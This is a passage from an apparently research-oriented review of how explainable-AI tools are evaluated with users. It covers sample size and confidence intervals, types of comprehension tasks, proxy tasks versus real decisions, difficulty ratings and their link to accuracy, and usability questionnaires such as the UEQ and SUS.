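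This is plausible, but two participants commented that they were unsure whether to count the "average of population", which suggests another possible problem. A local SHAP explanation starts from the average prediction, so they may have been looking at the correct chart and wondering whether its starting point counted as a feature.

Participants also rated each tool from 1 to 5. The median difference was two points in the chat's favour for ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding. There was no difference at the median for trust or willingness to use the tool again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave the two tools equal scores on every item. Barbu and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat mainly helps people with less exposure to dashboards. But this was only one participant, and clinical experience is not the same as experience with dashboards.

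All three interviewees had trouble when they first used the tools, and their difficulties varied with their training. A physiotherapy graduate who had not studied statistics struggled with statistical terms. A public health student who had studied statistics did not mention the terms, but missed having an overview of the conversation and found a dropdown menu on the dashboard confusing. A radiotherapy student understood the predictions easily but had difficulty producing graphs. All three recommended combining the chat and the dashboard. The energy specialists had all preferred the chat, but the studies differed in too many ways to show whether the order of the tools explained the different preferences.

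### What a handful of experts can show

A perfect score from five people is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that each person has the same probability *p* of answering a question correctly. The probability that all five do so is *p*⁵. The lower limit of an exact 95% interval, by the formula set out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

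*p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.48

Five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. The lower limit is 29% for three out of three and 83% for 20 out of 20.

For most usability work, Lewis and Sauro (2006), in *When 100% Really Isn't 100%*, recommend a less conservative interval than the exact method gives. When all five participants succeed, it runs from about 60% to 100%. For a single best estimate, they suggest adding one success and one failure, which gives 6/7, or 86%. With either interval, a test of five people cannot establish that nearly everyone would succeed.

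Asking each person more questions helps less than recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Even if the energy specialists' 15 answers with the chat, all correct, had come from 15 different people, the exact 95% confidence interval would extend down to 78%. That is well below the 93% observed with the dashboard, so people could be less accurate with the chat. Krjutškov and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is not significant, but still say it suggests that the chat "maintains or improves objective performance". The results give almost no support to the claim that it improves performance.

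Reliable comparisons usually take far more than five people. *Explanation Navigator* reports needing 53 participants in each of six groups, or 318 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. A within-subjects design can need fewer, but rarely as few as three or five. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found an average of 34.5 participants in healthcare studies, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Larger expert samples are possible. Barbu and colleagues cite studies with 30 healthcare professionals, 63 surgeons and physicians, and 223 dermatologists.

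Small studies are much better at finding faults. If a fault affects a third of users, the chance that at least one of five participants will encounter it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a fault that affects one user in ten, the chance is 41%. A single expert can also identify a problem that lay people would miss. One participant in the healthcare study pointed out that family doctors in Estonia do not have access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible on an X-ray, and that Estonian doctors measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

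The four physicians in the ventilation study found a more serious fault in the mock-up's simplified rules, which approximated how the system reached its recommendations. Three agreed that the rules were easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer. But all four considered the rules unsuitable for clinical practice, because less experienced colleagues might learn medical rules that nobody had validated. Jung and colleagues took this objection seriously despite the small sample and left the rules out of the nurses' session.

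## How task accuracy is measured

The energy specialists got nearly every question right with both tools, but they could answer most of the questions by finding information on the screen. Researchers can also ask what an explanation means, whether a prediction is wrong, or what to do about it. People can do well on questions about finding information and badly on the others, so an overall accuracy score means little unless readers know which questions were asked.

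### Six kinds of question

The table lists six kinds of question, roughly from least to most demanding. The examples use the purchase order described earlier, which had a predicted cost of 12 euros, 3 of which were attributed to urgency.

| Kind of question | Example | What the researcher checks the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value | What does the model predict for this order? | The number on the screen |
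| Read an explanation | Which input raised the prediction most? | The chart |
| Say what it means | What does the 3 next to "urgent" tell you? | A written model answer |
| Predict the output for a changed input | What would the model predict if the order were not urgent? | The model's output for the changed order |
| Spot a model error | Is this prediction badly wrong? | The actual cost |
| Make the real decision | Should someone step in to reduce the cost? | The outcome, or the judgement of other experts |

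The first two kinds mainly test whether people can navigate the tool. A participant can report that urgency has the longest bar without knowing that the bar describes a prediction or that it starts from an average. The third kind tests that knowledge directly.

Researchers call the fourth kind counterfactual simulation, but they use the term in two ways. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as seeing an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicting the output for a changed input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the participant instead chooses a change to one attribute that would give a different prediction.

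Both versions are hard to answer from a feature attribution chart, because the chart does not contain the answer. A participant might subtract urgency's 3 euros from 12 and say that the model would predict 9 for a non-urgent order. But the 3 comes from a comparison with the average prediction, and the model could well predict something else for the changed order. A what-if function removes this difficulty by calculating the answer. Both tools could do this for the energy specialists' question about indoor temperature.

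The researcher needs cases with known outcomes for the last two kinds, including some that the model got wrong. None of the 18 IBM tasks was of these kinds or required a prediction about a changed case.

The six kinds don't form a strict hierarchy, because people can sometimes predict a model's output without being able to say how it works. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 51 people saw fully correct explanations of a simulated AI, and 23 of them correctly predicted at least 80% of its decisions. Of those 23, 12 named the pattern the AI used, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. The reverse was rarer, with only two of the 14 people who named the right pattern scoring below 80%. Some of the good predictors who didn't name the right pattern may have understood it but been unable to put it into words.

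### Marking the answers

When participants predict what a model will do, their answers are scored against the model's actual output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) tested explanations of a model that identifies birds. A participant who recognised the bird could still be marked wrong for not predicting the model's mistake. This rule could be especially hard on domain experts, who may answer from their own knowledge of the subject.

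Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark if only one option is right. In *XSearch*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked programmers which of five pieces of code did what a written query described. Two of the authors independently checked the correct answer to each question.

Answers in participants' own words need more judgement, so two people should mark them separately. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, two coders used the same guidelines to classify 200 descriptions of the AI's pattern. They agreed on 173 (86.5%) and settled the other 27 by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement.

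Half marks give credit for partial knowledge but make averages harder to interpret. A group could average 0.5 because half the people were right and half were wrong, or because everybody was half right. Reporting the number of full, half and zero marks would distinguish these cases.

A "cannot tell" option gives people an alternative to guessing, so the researcher can distinguish those who couldn't find an answer from those who were mistaken. In the healthcare study of the Explainability Assistant, two of the five participants wrote that they couldn't find the dashboard's description of the data, which is more useful to a designer than two wrong guesses. "Cannot tell" can also be the right answer, for instance when people are asked whether removing the urgent flag would save the company 3 euros. All 18 IBM questions had an answer on the dashboard, so none tested whether people recognised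 the limits of the explanations.

Researchers can also correct scores for guessing. Suppose that participants know the answer to a share *q* of the questions and guess the rest at random among *k* options. Their expected accuracy *p* is then:

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*

Solving for *q* gives the corrected score:

*q* = (*p* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

In the IBM study, task 7 asked whether the strongest influencer raised or lowered the prediction. With two possible answers and an accuracy of 0.90, the score corrected for guessing is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. The correction is smaller with more options. A score of 0.80 on Liu and colleagues' five-option questions becomes 0.75.

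The formula is only a rough guide, because few people guess completely at random. Someone who can rule out three of five options has an even chance of guessing right, while an attractive wrong option can bring scores below chance. The formula also cannot correct for clues in the questions. Task 8 in the IBM study asked how much the same influencer would "raise" the prediction, which revealed the answer to task 7 for anyone who read ahead or went back.

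### The IBM scores by type of question

Overall accuracy in the IBM study was 0.86, but it varied with what the tasks required. The figures below are averages, for each group of tasks, of the task means that Galanti and colleagues published.

| What participants had to do | Tasks about costs and predictions | Tasks about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Read off a value | 0.98 (tasks 2, 3, 4) | 0.91 (tasks 8, 9, 10, 12) |
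| Say whether an influencer has an effect, or in which direction | – | 0.93 (tasks 7, 11) |
| Pick out the strongest or most frequent influencers | – | 0.83 (tasks 6, 13, 14, 16, 18) |
| Say what a figure or bar means | 0.77 (tasks 1, 5) | 0.67 (tasks 15, 17) |
| All tasks | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Participants did slightly worse on the 13 tasks about explanations than on the five about costs and predictions. In both sets of tasks, they could usually read off a value but had more trouble saying what it meant, and this gap was much larger than the one between the two sets.

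Half marks make the results for tasks 15 and 17 look better than they were. The published means and standard deviations fit only one combination of marks for each task. On task 15, 11 participants got full marks, eight got half and one got nothing. On task 17, seven got full marks, nine got half and four got nothing. Participants gave a fully correct account of a bar in 18 of 40 attempts, or 45%. When they only had to read a value from an explanation, 89% of their answers were fully correct by the same calculation.

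Two tasks provide limited evidence, and task 17 concerned the confusing current-cost influencer. Participants might have given better answers about a more ordinary influencer. But nearly half failed to get full marks on task 15 too, and that task concerned an ordinary process activity.

The overall mean also depends on how many questions of each type the test included. If half the questions had asked participants to read a value from an explanation and half had asked what a bar means, the same people using the same dashboard would have averaged about 0.79. Galanti and colleagues conclude that explanations are "generally comprehensible". There is good evidence that participants could find and read the explanations, but considerably weaker evidence that they understood them.

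### Predicting the model and making decisions

Even if participants answered every question about an explanation correctly, that would not show that the explanation improves decisions. Many researchers still replace the real decision with a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output. They assume that explanations that help with the proxy task will also help with the real decision.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with lay people. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either a list of the main ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of plates it judged similar.

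In the proxy experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers and scored 64% with both kinds of explanation. In a second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. When the AI was wrong, however, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% with the ingredient lists, a difference that the proxy experiment did not reveal.

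Participants' preferences also reversed. In the proxy experiment, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision experiment, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though it left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. A third study gave this idea some support. Eleven people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method in usability testing, could make explanations look more useful than they would be in everyday work.

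*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* defends proxy tasks as a minimum requirement, arguing that explanations that cannot help people predict an AI in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. On this view, a poor score is evidence that an explanation won't help in practice, but a good score only justifies a further test. This may overstate what a poor score shows, since an explanation could help someone check a case without helping them predict the model.

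The food experiments also provide little evidence about experts, who can check an explanation against their own knowledge. People who judged the plates without the AI were right only 46% of the time, no better than chance.

### Decisions by factory workers and radiologists

Two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provide evidence that explanations can help experts decide. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. Everyone saw a score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap highlighting the areas of the image that influenced the score.

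Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading, because a worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective boards rejected and the share of faultless boards approved. A worker who approved every board would score 50% on this measure.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
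|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and 4.7 for the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). Decisions took about as long with heatmaps as without.

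The workers followed the AI more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. The radiologists agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, although the drop in how often they overruled wrong predictions may be due to chance. They found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, so their improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Agreeing more often raised their average performance because the AI was usually right, but with a less accurate AI it could have made their decisions worse. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, explanations also increased agreement with the AI but did not significantly improve accuracy.

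Domain knowledge explains little of the workers' gain. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to lay people recruited online, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the workers' accuracy. A heatmap shows people where to look, and they can then see whether a component is missing.

### Programmers and security specialists

Liu and colleagues' explanations for code search gave similar help. They highlighted each requirement in a query and the lines of code that appeared to meet it. The 20 participants were students and research staff from four universities, and half of them saw the explanations. After five practice questions, the group with explanations chose the right code in 80% of the 20 test questions, compared with 69.5% for the other group (p = 0.03), and took 38% less time. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 75% and 62%.

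In one question, participants had to choose code that merges two sets of entries and overwrites any that already exist. A wrong option merged the sets but left existing entries unchanged. In interviews, participants who saw no explanations said they chose code because it shared keywords with the query, which could lead someone to miss this difference.

The researchers paired participants with similar backgrounds, but the two groups still differed in experience. The scores reported for each level of experience fit only one division of the participants: five experts, one intermediate programmer and four novices with explanations, and three experts, one intermediate and six novices without. This imbalance does not explain the overall gain in accuracy, since the explanation group would still have averaged about 79% with the other group's mix of experience. The paper also claims a "leveling up"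 effect, in which intermediate programmers with explanations outperformed experts without them, but having only one intermediate in each group undermines that claim. Novices with explanations were barely more accurate than novices without them, scoring 76% compared with 75%.

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, August 2026), a larger between-subjects study, found that explanations did not improve performance. The 139 participants, who had cybersecurity knowledge, worked with an AI to block malicious internet domains. Explanations did not increase perceived workload, but people who used them reported lower trust in the AI. Participants' comments suggest that they applied their own criteria, and Roch and colleagues think that seeing the AI's cutoff for malicious domains may have introduced ambiguity. The study could have missed a small benefit, but the result counts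 against assuming that experts will decide better once they can see an AI's reasons.

The results may differ because people could check some explanations more easily than others. A missing component is visible on the board, and a programmer can read the highlighted line. But a security specialist who learns which features made a domain look suspicious still has to judge whether those features are good evidence.

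*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three quantities that can help investigate a result like the one in cybersecurity: the best performance achievable with the explanation, the part of its potential value that people's own decisions don't already capture, and the improvement people actually make with it. If the second is close to zero, the explanation has little to add for these users. If the second is large and the third is small, people are failing to use useful information in the explanation, and a clearer display or better instruction might help.

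Many studies cannot separate the value of explanations from the value of the AI's advice. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found positive results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working with AI to people working alone. Explainability and the communication of uncertainty, which featured in 53 studies, had both positive and negative effects.

The closest evidence in process mining comes from Chae and colleagues, who collected participants' loan decisions before and after showing them an explanation. Among people who saw counterfactual explanations, the average score rose from 2.39 to 2.84 if they had been told the AI was not very accurate, and from 1.70 to 1.85 if they had been told it was highly accurate. The second group agreed with the AI more than any other group did, including when it was wrong. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect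 of the explanation from the effect of taking a second look.

These studies do not show whether the people who interpret an explanation best also make the best decisions with it. Buçinca and colleagues tested the proxy task and real decisions in separate experiments, and Liu and colleagues measured only the accuracy and speed of people's choices. A more direct test would ask the same experts to say what several explanations mean and then decide real cases, including some the model gets wrong. For the IBM dashboard, analysts who could say what a bar meant would also have to decide which expensive cases needed attention.

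## Perceived difficulty and how far it tracks accuracy

If difficulty ratings tracked accuracy closely, researchers could use them to find the explanations that people misread, which would be much quicker than marking answers. In the IBM study, participants tended to find tasks with low accuracy harder, but that is weak evidence that individual participants knew when they were wrong.

### One question after each task

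The five-point difficulty question in the IBM study ("Overall this task was") comes from Tedesco and Tullis's 2006 comparison of post-task questions, which had over 1,100 respondents. Galanti and colleagues wrote that they chose it because its correlation with performance was the most reliable in small samples. Sauro and Dumas (2009), in *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires*, describe Tedesco and Tullis's result differently. They report that all the questions correlated with task time, and that this one stood out because it agreed best with the full set of ratings and was the most sensitive in small samples.

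The best-known version today is the seven-point Single Ease Question. Sauro and Lewis (2024), in *The Evolution of the Single Ease Question (SEQ)*, trace it to the 2006 item. Both the 2006 item and the Single Ease Question run from "very difficult" to "very easy", so a higher score means an easier task, whereas in the IBM study it means a harder one. Reversing the ends made no significant difference to average ratings in a 2022 experiment, but anyone comparing studies has to check which end of each scale means "easy".

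The IBM average of 2.39 on a five-point scale becomes about 4.9 when converted to a seven-point scale and reversed so that higher scores mean easier tasks. That is within Sauro and Lewis's "easy" range but below the average of about 5.5 they report for the Single Ease Question. The IBM tasks may therefore have felt harder than typical usability tasks, although participants did well on them. The conversion is rough because people may use five-point and seven-point scales differently.

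The main advantage of a rating after each task is that it shows which tasks people find hard. Sauro and Dumas asked 26 people to do the same five tasks in two versions of a program for reporting travel expenses. Participants also filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), ten statements about the whole product that give one score from 0 to 100. They rated one version much less usable on the SUS. The task ratings showed that creating a report and editing a saved one accounted for most of the difference, while finding an old report was about equally hard in both.

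Ten of the 26 participants had never used either version and the other 16 had used both, but the two groups' results did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence that familiarity with the tool doesn't affect difficulty ratings. Everyone watched a slide show of each task before first attempting it, which may have removed most of the newcomers' disadvantage, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

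### Workload forms and timing

A workload questionnaire gives researchers more detail about what made a task hard. The most familiar is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six items: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the version given in HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), participants rate mental demand by how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required. Participants then weight the six items by importance, and the researcher combines ratings and weights into one score. Many researchers skip the weights and report a "raw" score.

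Researchers can use the separate items to distinguish someone who felt rushed from someone who was confused. The performance item is the closest to a measure of whether people think they got the task right, but the total score combines it with the other five. Six items are also a lot to answer 18 times in a session, so researchers often give the form once for each tool.

Ratings at the end of a session can depend too much on what happened last. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, cite evidence of this recency effect in ratings of satisfaction and workload. In the IBM study, the hardest task was the second to last, so it may have skewed participants' answers to the questionnaires they filled in shortly afterwards.

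But delay does not always change a rating. In *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability*, people rated a website, a can opener and a digital timer. Average ratings from memory were statistically indistinguishable from those given right after use. People may remember their overall impression of a product after a delay, but few could remember how each of 18 similar tasks had felt.

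### The correlation in the IBM study

The averages that Galanti and colleagues published for the 18 tasks make it possible to calculate how closely accuracy and difficulty matched. A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Here it should be negative, because a higher rating means a harder task. If *a* and *d* are a task's accuracy and difficulty, each minus the average for all tasks, then:

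*r* = Σ*ad* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*d*²) = −0.704 / √(0.238 × 4.078) ≈ −0.71

This correlation is strong, but much of it comes from task 17, which was about current cost. Accuracy on that task was 0.28 below average and its difficulty rating was 1.16 above average. The product of these two deviations, −0.32, is nearly half of the −0.704 total. Without task 17, the correlation weakens to −0.56, and the variation the two measures share (*r*²) drops from 51% to 32%.

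The correlation is weaker still, at about −0.35, for the 12 explanation tasks other than task 17. With so few tasks, that is compatible with no relationship. The one very confusing explanation stood out in the difficulty ratings, but the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

### Task averages and individual mistakes

Even a perfect correlation between task averages would not show that the people who got a task wrong were the ones who found it hard. On task 13, for example, six of the 20 participants failed and the average difficulty rating was 2.45. The published mean and standard deviation would fit a group in which those six had some sense that they were wrong, giving an average rating of 3.5 while the other 14 averaged 2.0. The same figures would fit equally well if the six had no such sense and all rated the task "easy" (2), while the others averaged 2.6.

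Telling these cases apart requires comparing each person's answer to a task with that person's rating of it. The researchers had 360 such pairs, from 20 people and 18 tasks, but published only the averages.

Sauro and Lewis collected 97 sets of results from 90 usability tests, mostly in industry, and 39 of the sets included ratings after each task. The ratings correlated with task completion at 0.68 for task averages but 0.42 for single attempts. Averaging removes much of the variation between people, including differences in how they use the scale. MeasuringU, a research firm, notes that some people rate nearly every task 6 or 7 while others use the full range. In a sample of the data that Sauro and Lewis printed, one person gave all four tasks the same rating despite failing one of them.

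Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, found much weaker relationships. They requested the raw data behind 386 papers and were able to analyse 73 data sets. In six of the studies, participants had also judged how well they had done, for instance by rating the accuracy of their answers. These judgements did not correlate significantly with actual performance, and the correlations ranged from −0.23 in one study to 0.80 in another.

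| What the researchers correlated | Source | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after each task and completion, by task average | Sauro and Lewis | 0.68 |
| Ratings after each task and completion, by single attempt | Sauro and Lewis | 0.42 |
| Ratings after the whole test and completion | Sauro and Lewis | 0.24 |
| Satisfaction and effectiveness, many kinds of measure | Hornbæk and Law | 0.16 |
| People's judgement of their own performance and actual performance | Hornbæk and Law | 0.22 (not significant) |

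The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Many of the satisfaction ratings that Hornbæk and Law analysed were collected after the whole test, and Sauro and Lewis also found a weak correlation for such ratings. The tasks also differed, since industry tests mostly used routine tasks with a definite end, such as submitting an expense report, while the academic studies ranged from clicking on targets to writing essays. Hornbæk and Law found that correlations were weaker for more complex measures of success, such as the quality of the result, but not for harder tasks.

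Questions about what an explanation means probably resemble the academic studies more closely. Someone filing an expense report usually knows whether it went through, but someone who misreads a bar chart gets no sign of the mistake. Sauro and Lewis point out that people may not notice errors in the outcome of a task, which would weaken the correlation between those errors and ratings.

### Errors that feel easy

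Tasks 13 and 14 in the IBM study show that participants can rate a task harder than another yet do better on it. In task 14, participants had to re-sort the influencers by median and name the strongest one. They rated its difficulty 2.80, the third highest, but 18 of the 20 got it right. Task 13, naming the most frequent influencer, was rated easier, at 2.45, close to the average for all tasks, but only 14 got it right. With 20 people, both differences could be due to chance. A designer who relied on the ratings would still have started with task 14 and might never have noticed that some newcomers did not understand the colour coding.

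Participants rated task 12 even easier. Only tasks 3 and 4, which everyone got right, had lower difficulty ratings, yet three people failed task 12. Participants had to find how much a "Network Adjustment Requested" affected the predicted cost, a figure that an analyst might well want to put in a report.

Designers should take it seriously when users do well on a task but find it hard, because the task still takes extra effort. McGee reports in *Master Usability Scaling* that users in Oracle's tests often described significant problems with products on which they had performed satisfactorily. Errors are more worrying when the task feels easy, because users then have no reason to slow down, check their work or ask a colleague, as they probably would if it felt hard.

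Such errors matter especially in an explanation tool because people use it partly to decide whether to rely on a prediction. An analyst who takes the longest bar for the most frequent influencer will see nothing to correct the mistake, and may change the wrong part of the process. The tooltips that Galanti and colleagues planned could help people who know they are confused, but someone who feels sure what a dark bar means is unlikely to hover over it to check. For task 13, a permanent legend next to the chart would work better.

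### Overestimated understanding

Psychologists call a related problem the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people think they know how everyday things such as bicycles and zips work, but lose confidence when they have to explain them in detail.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik et al. (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who were reading additive local explanations, such as those SHAP produces. Readers of these explanations have to work out for themselves how the model behaves in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. A study that collected only the first rating would have overestimated how clear the explanations were.

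Explanations may feel easy partly because of what they leave out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested separately whether people understood what an explanation stated and whether they recognised what it did not specify. Participants rated explanations as easy when they had understood the stated information, but the explanations they found easiest were also ones whose limits they understood poorly. Someone who mistakes urgency's 3 euros in the purchase-order example for a possible saving makes this kind of error without finding the chart difficult to read.

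A 2024 survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cites a finding that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts but are more prone to "illusory satisfaction". Many domain experts are AI novices. Confidence in their own field could reduce the problem by helping them spot an implausible explanation, but it could also worsen it, because they may fill gaps in the explanation with what they already know.

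Chat-based tools could add to the illusion. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that using ChatGPT magnifies it, measured as the gap between how well people thought they could explain something and how they later rated the explanation they gave. The finding is about explaining general phenomena, so it may not carry over to a chat about one model's predictions. It is still a reason to be cautious about the healthcare study of the Explainability Assistant, whose participants rated their own understanding higher with the chat than with the dashboard.

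*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) argues that interactive explanations give people more information but do not guarantee that they understand it. It proposes combining explanations that complement each other instead.

Researchers can look for the illusion directly by asking participants how sure they are of each answer. If participants feel 80% sure of a set of answers and get 80% of them right, their confidence is well calibrated. If they get only 50% right, they are overconfident. The questions with the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy are the ones to fix first. In *Metacognition and system usability*, Ackerman, Parush and colleagues proposed a similar approach for software in general, using methods from research on how people judge their own thinking to measure performance and perceived usability for each task. Asking about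 confidence separates uncertainty from effort, which a difficulty rating combines, since people can work hard on a task and still be certain of their answer.

### Workload and a learning curve in ExCritique

A workload score can also hide changes as people learn a tool. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, tested software for checking explanations that AI models write about images. It shows thousands of explanations on an interactive map, along with automated quality scores, and lets users filter the explanations. They compared it with a spreadsheet-style interface that had the same kinds of information but no interactive filtering.

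The 16 participants were 12 PhD students, an undergraduate, a postdoctoral researcher and two industry scientists, all with experience of developing or evaluating machine-learning models. The software is meant for people with this experience, so they were suitable participants. But they were not domain experts in the usual sense, and their ratings are weak evidence of how difficult doctors or bank staff would find an unfamiliar explanation tool.

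Each person used both interfaces, in varied order and with different data. After a demonstration of about five minutes and some practice, they had ten minutes to find as many faulty explanations or questionable scores as they could.

| | ExCritique | Spreadsheet-style interface |
|---|---|---|
| Potential problems found (mean) | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| Understanding of explanation quality, self-rated (median, 1–7) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
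| SUS (mean, higher is better) | 69.69 | 72.50 |
| Raw NASA-TLX (mean, lower is better) | 26.98 | 27.76 |

Participants flagged more potential problems when they used ExCritique (p = 0.04) and felt they understood the explanations' quality better. Nobody checked whether the problems were real, so the extra ones could include false alarms, and the study cannot show whether participants' greater sense of understanding was justified.

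The SUS and workload scores barely differed, but Hossain and colleagues describe a learning curve with ExCritique, especially for people who did not know the quality scores. One participant said it took a while to work out how to find problematic examples, but it was "pretty easy" after that. A single workload rating at the end of ten minutes combines the early struggle with the later ease, so two interfaces could get the same score for different reasons.

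Hossain and colleagues go further and predict that ExCritique's advantage will grow as people get used to it. That is plausible, but each person used the interface for only one timed session. If participants had rated how hard each problem was to find as they went along, their ratings would have shown whether the work got easier even within the ten minutes.

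## What questionnaires on clarity measure

Besides asking about individual tasks, researchers usually want to know whether the tool as a whole is clear. They tend to ask at the end of the session, using a general software questionnaire. Its scores combine how clear the displayed information is with how easy the software is to learn, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the explanations are unclear.

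### The four word pairs behind perspicuity

The perspicuity score in the UEQ comes from four pairs of opposites, as Schrepp, Hinderks and Thomaschewski (2017), in *Construction of a Benchmark for the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ)*, list them:

- not understandable / understandable
- difficult to learn / easy to learn
- complicated / easy
- confusing / clear

For each of four word pairs, participants mark one of seven positions from the negative word (−3) to the positive one (+3), and the score is the average of the four answers.

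Only one pair mentions learning, but the perspicuity scale as a whole is meant to capture it. The *User Experience Questionnaire Handbook* (Schrepp, 2023) describes perspicuity as how easy it is to get familiar with a product and learn to use it. The other three pairs don't specify what is clear or confusing. A participant who marked the IBM dashboard as "confusing" may have meant the bars, the filters, the layout or the bank's names for its activities.

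Two people can therefore give the same score for different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Positive word in the pair | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | +2 | 0 |
| Easy to learn | −1 | +3 |
| Easy | +1 | +1 |
| Clear | +2 | 0 |
| **Perspicuity** | **1.0** | **1.0** |

A took a while to learn the software but found it clear. B learned it at once but found what it displayed neither clear nor unclear. Training might help A, while B probably needs better explanations. Researchers can tell these cases apart by looking at the average for each word pair. Schrepp recommends doing so in small samples when it is uncertain whether the answers within a scale belong together.

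Schrepp also suggests checking for careless answers by looking for gaps of more than three points between a person's best and worst answers on the same scale. With an explanation tool, such a gap could be sincere, since a dashboard can be very easy to operate and still confusing. The check allows for this, because a response counts as suspicious only if the gap appears on two or three scales.

The short form of the questionnaire has eight pairs, four of them about practical qualities. Those four include "complicated/easy" and "confusing/clear" but not the pairs about learning and understanding, according to *Selecting the Appropriate User Experience Questionnaire and Guidance for Interpretation* (Kollmorgen, Hinderks and Thomaschewski, 2025). *Usability, User Experience, and Acceptability of the Trail Making Test* (2026), a study of a cognitive test in virtual reality, used this form, so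 its practical score is not comparable with IBM's perspicuity score.

A modular version, the UEQ+, lets researchers choose from 27 scales. The Intuitive Use scale covers whether people can use a product immediately, without training or help. The Quality of Content scale covers whether the information is up to date, well prepared and interesting. Using both would help separate ratings of the software from ratings of the information it displays. But people can find information well prepared and still misunderstand it.

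Perspicuity can also be the weak point of a product whose main job is not to explain predictions. *SemTUI* (2022) tested a tool for adding information to tables of data. Users rated it in the top category for efficiency, dependability and stimulation, but below average for perspicuity. In *Usability testing of EatsUp®* (Prafiantini, Agustina and colleagues, 2025), 30 Indonesian teenagers rated a diet app, most of them after at least a week of use. The app reached the top category on every scale except perspicuity, where it was in the second. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to blame explanations for a weak perspicuity score without other evidence.

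### Statements about learning in the SUS and PSSUQ

Participants rate each SUS statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable to the product and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, so the scoring reverses the even ones:

SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (odd answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even answers)]

Suppose a participant answers the odd-numbered statements 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the even-numbered ones 2, 4, 2, 2 and 4. The odd answers contribute 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 13 points and the even ones 3 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. The score is 2.5 × (13 + 11) = 60.

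UXPA's *SUStisfied?*, a 2011 article by Sauro for user-experience professionals, gives 68 as the average across almost 500 studies, so 60 is below average. But this participant's two worst answers were to statements 4 and 10, about needing technical support and having to learn a lot before getting started. Statistical analyses have identified these two statements as a separate measure of learnability. If the participant had answered 2 to both, the score would have been 70, slightly above average. Reporting the two statements separately would show that the low score came from difficulty learning to use the tool.

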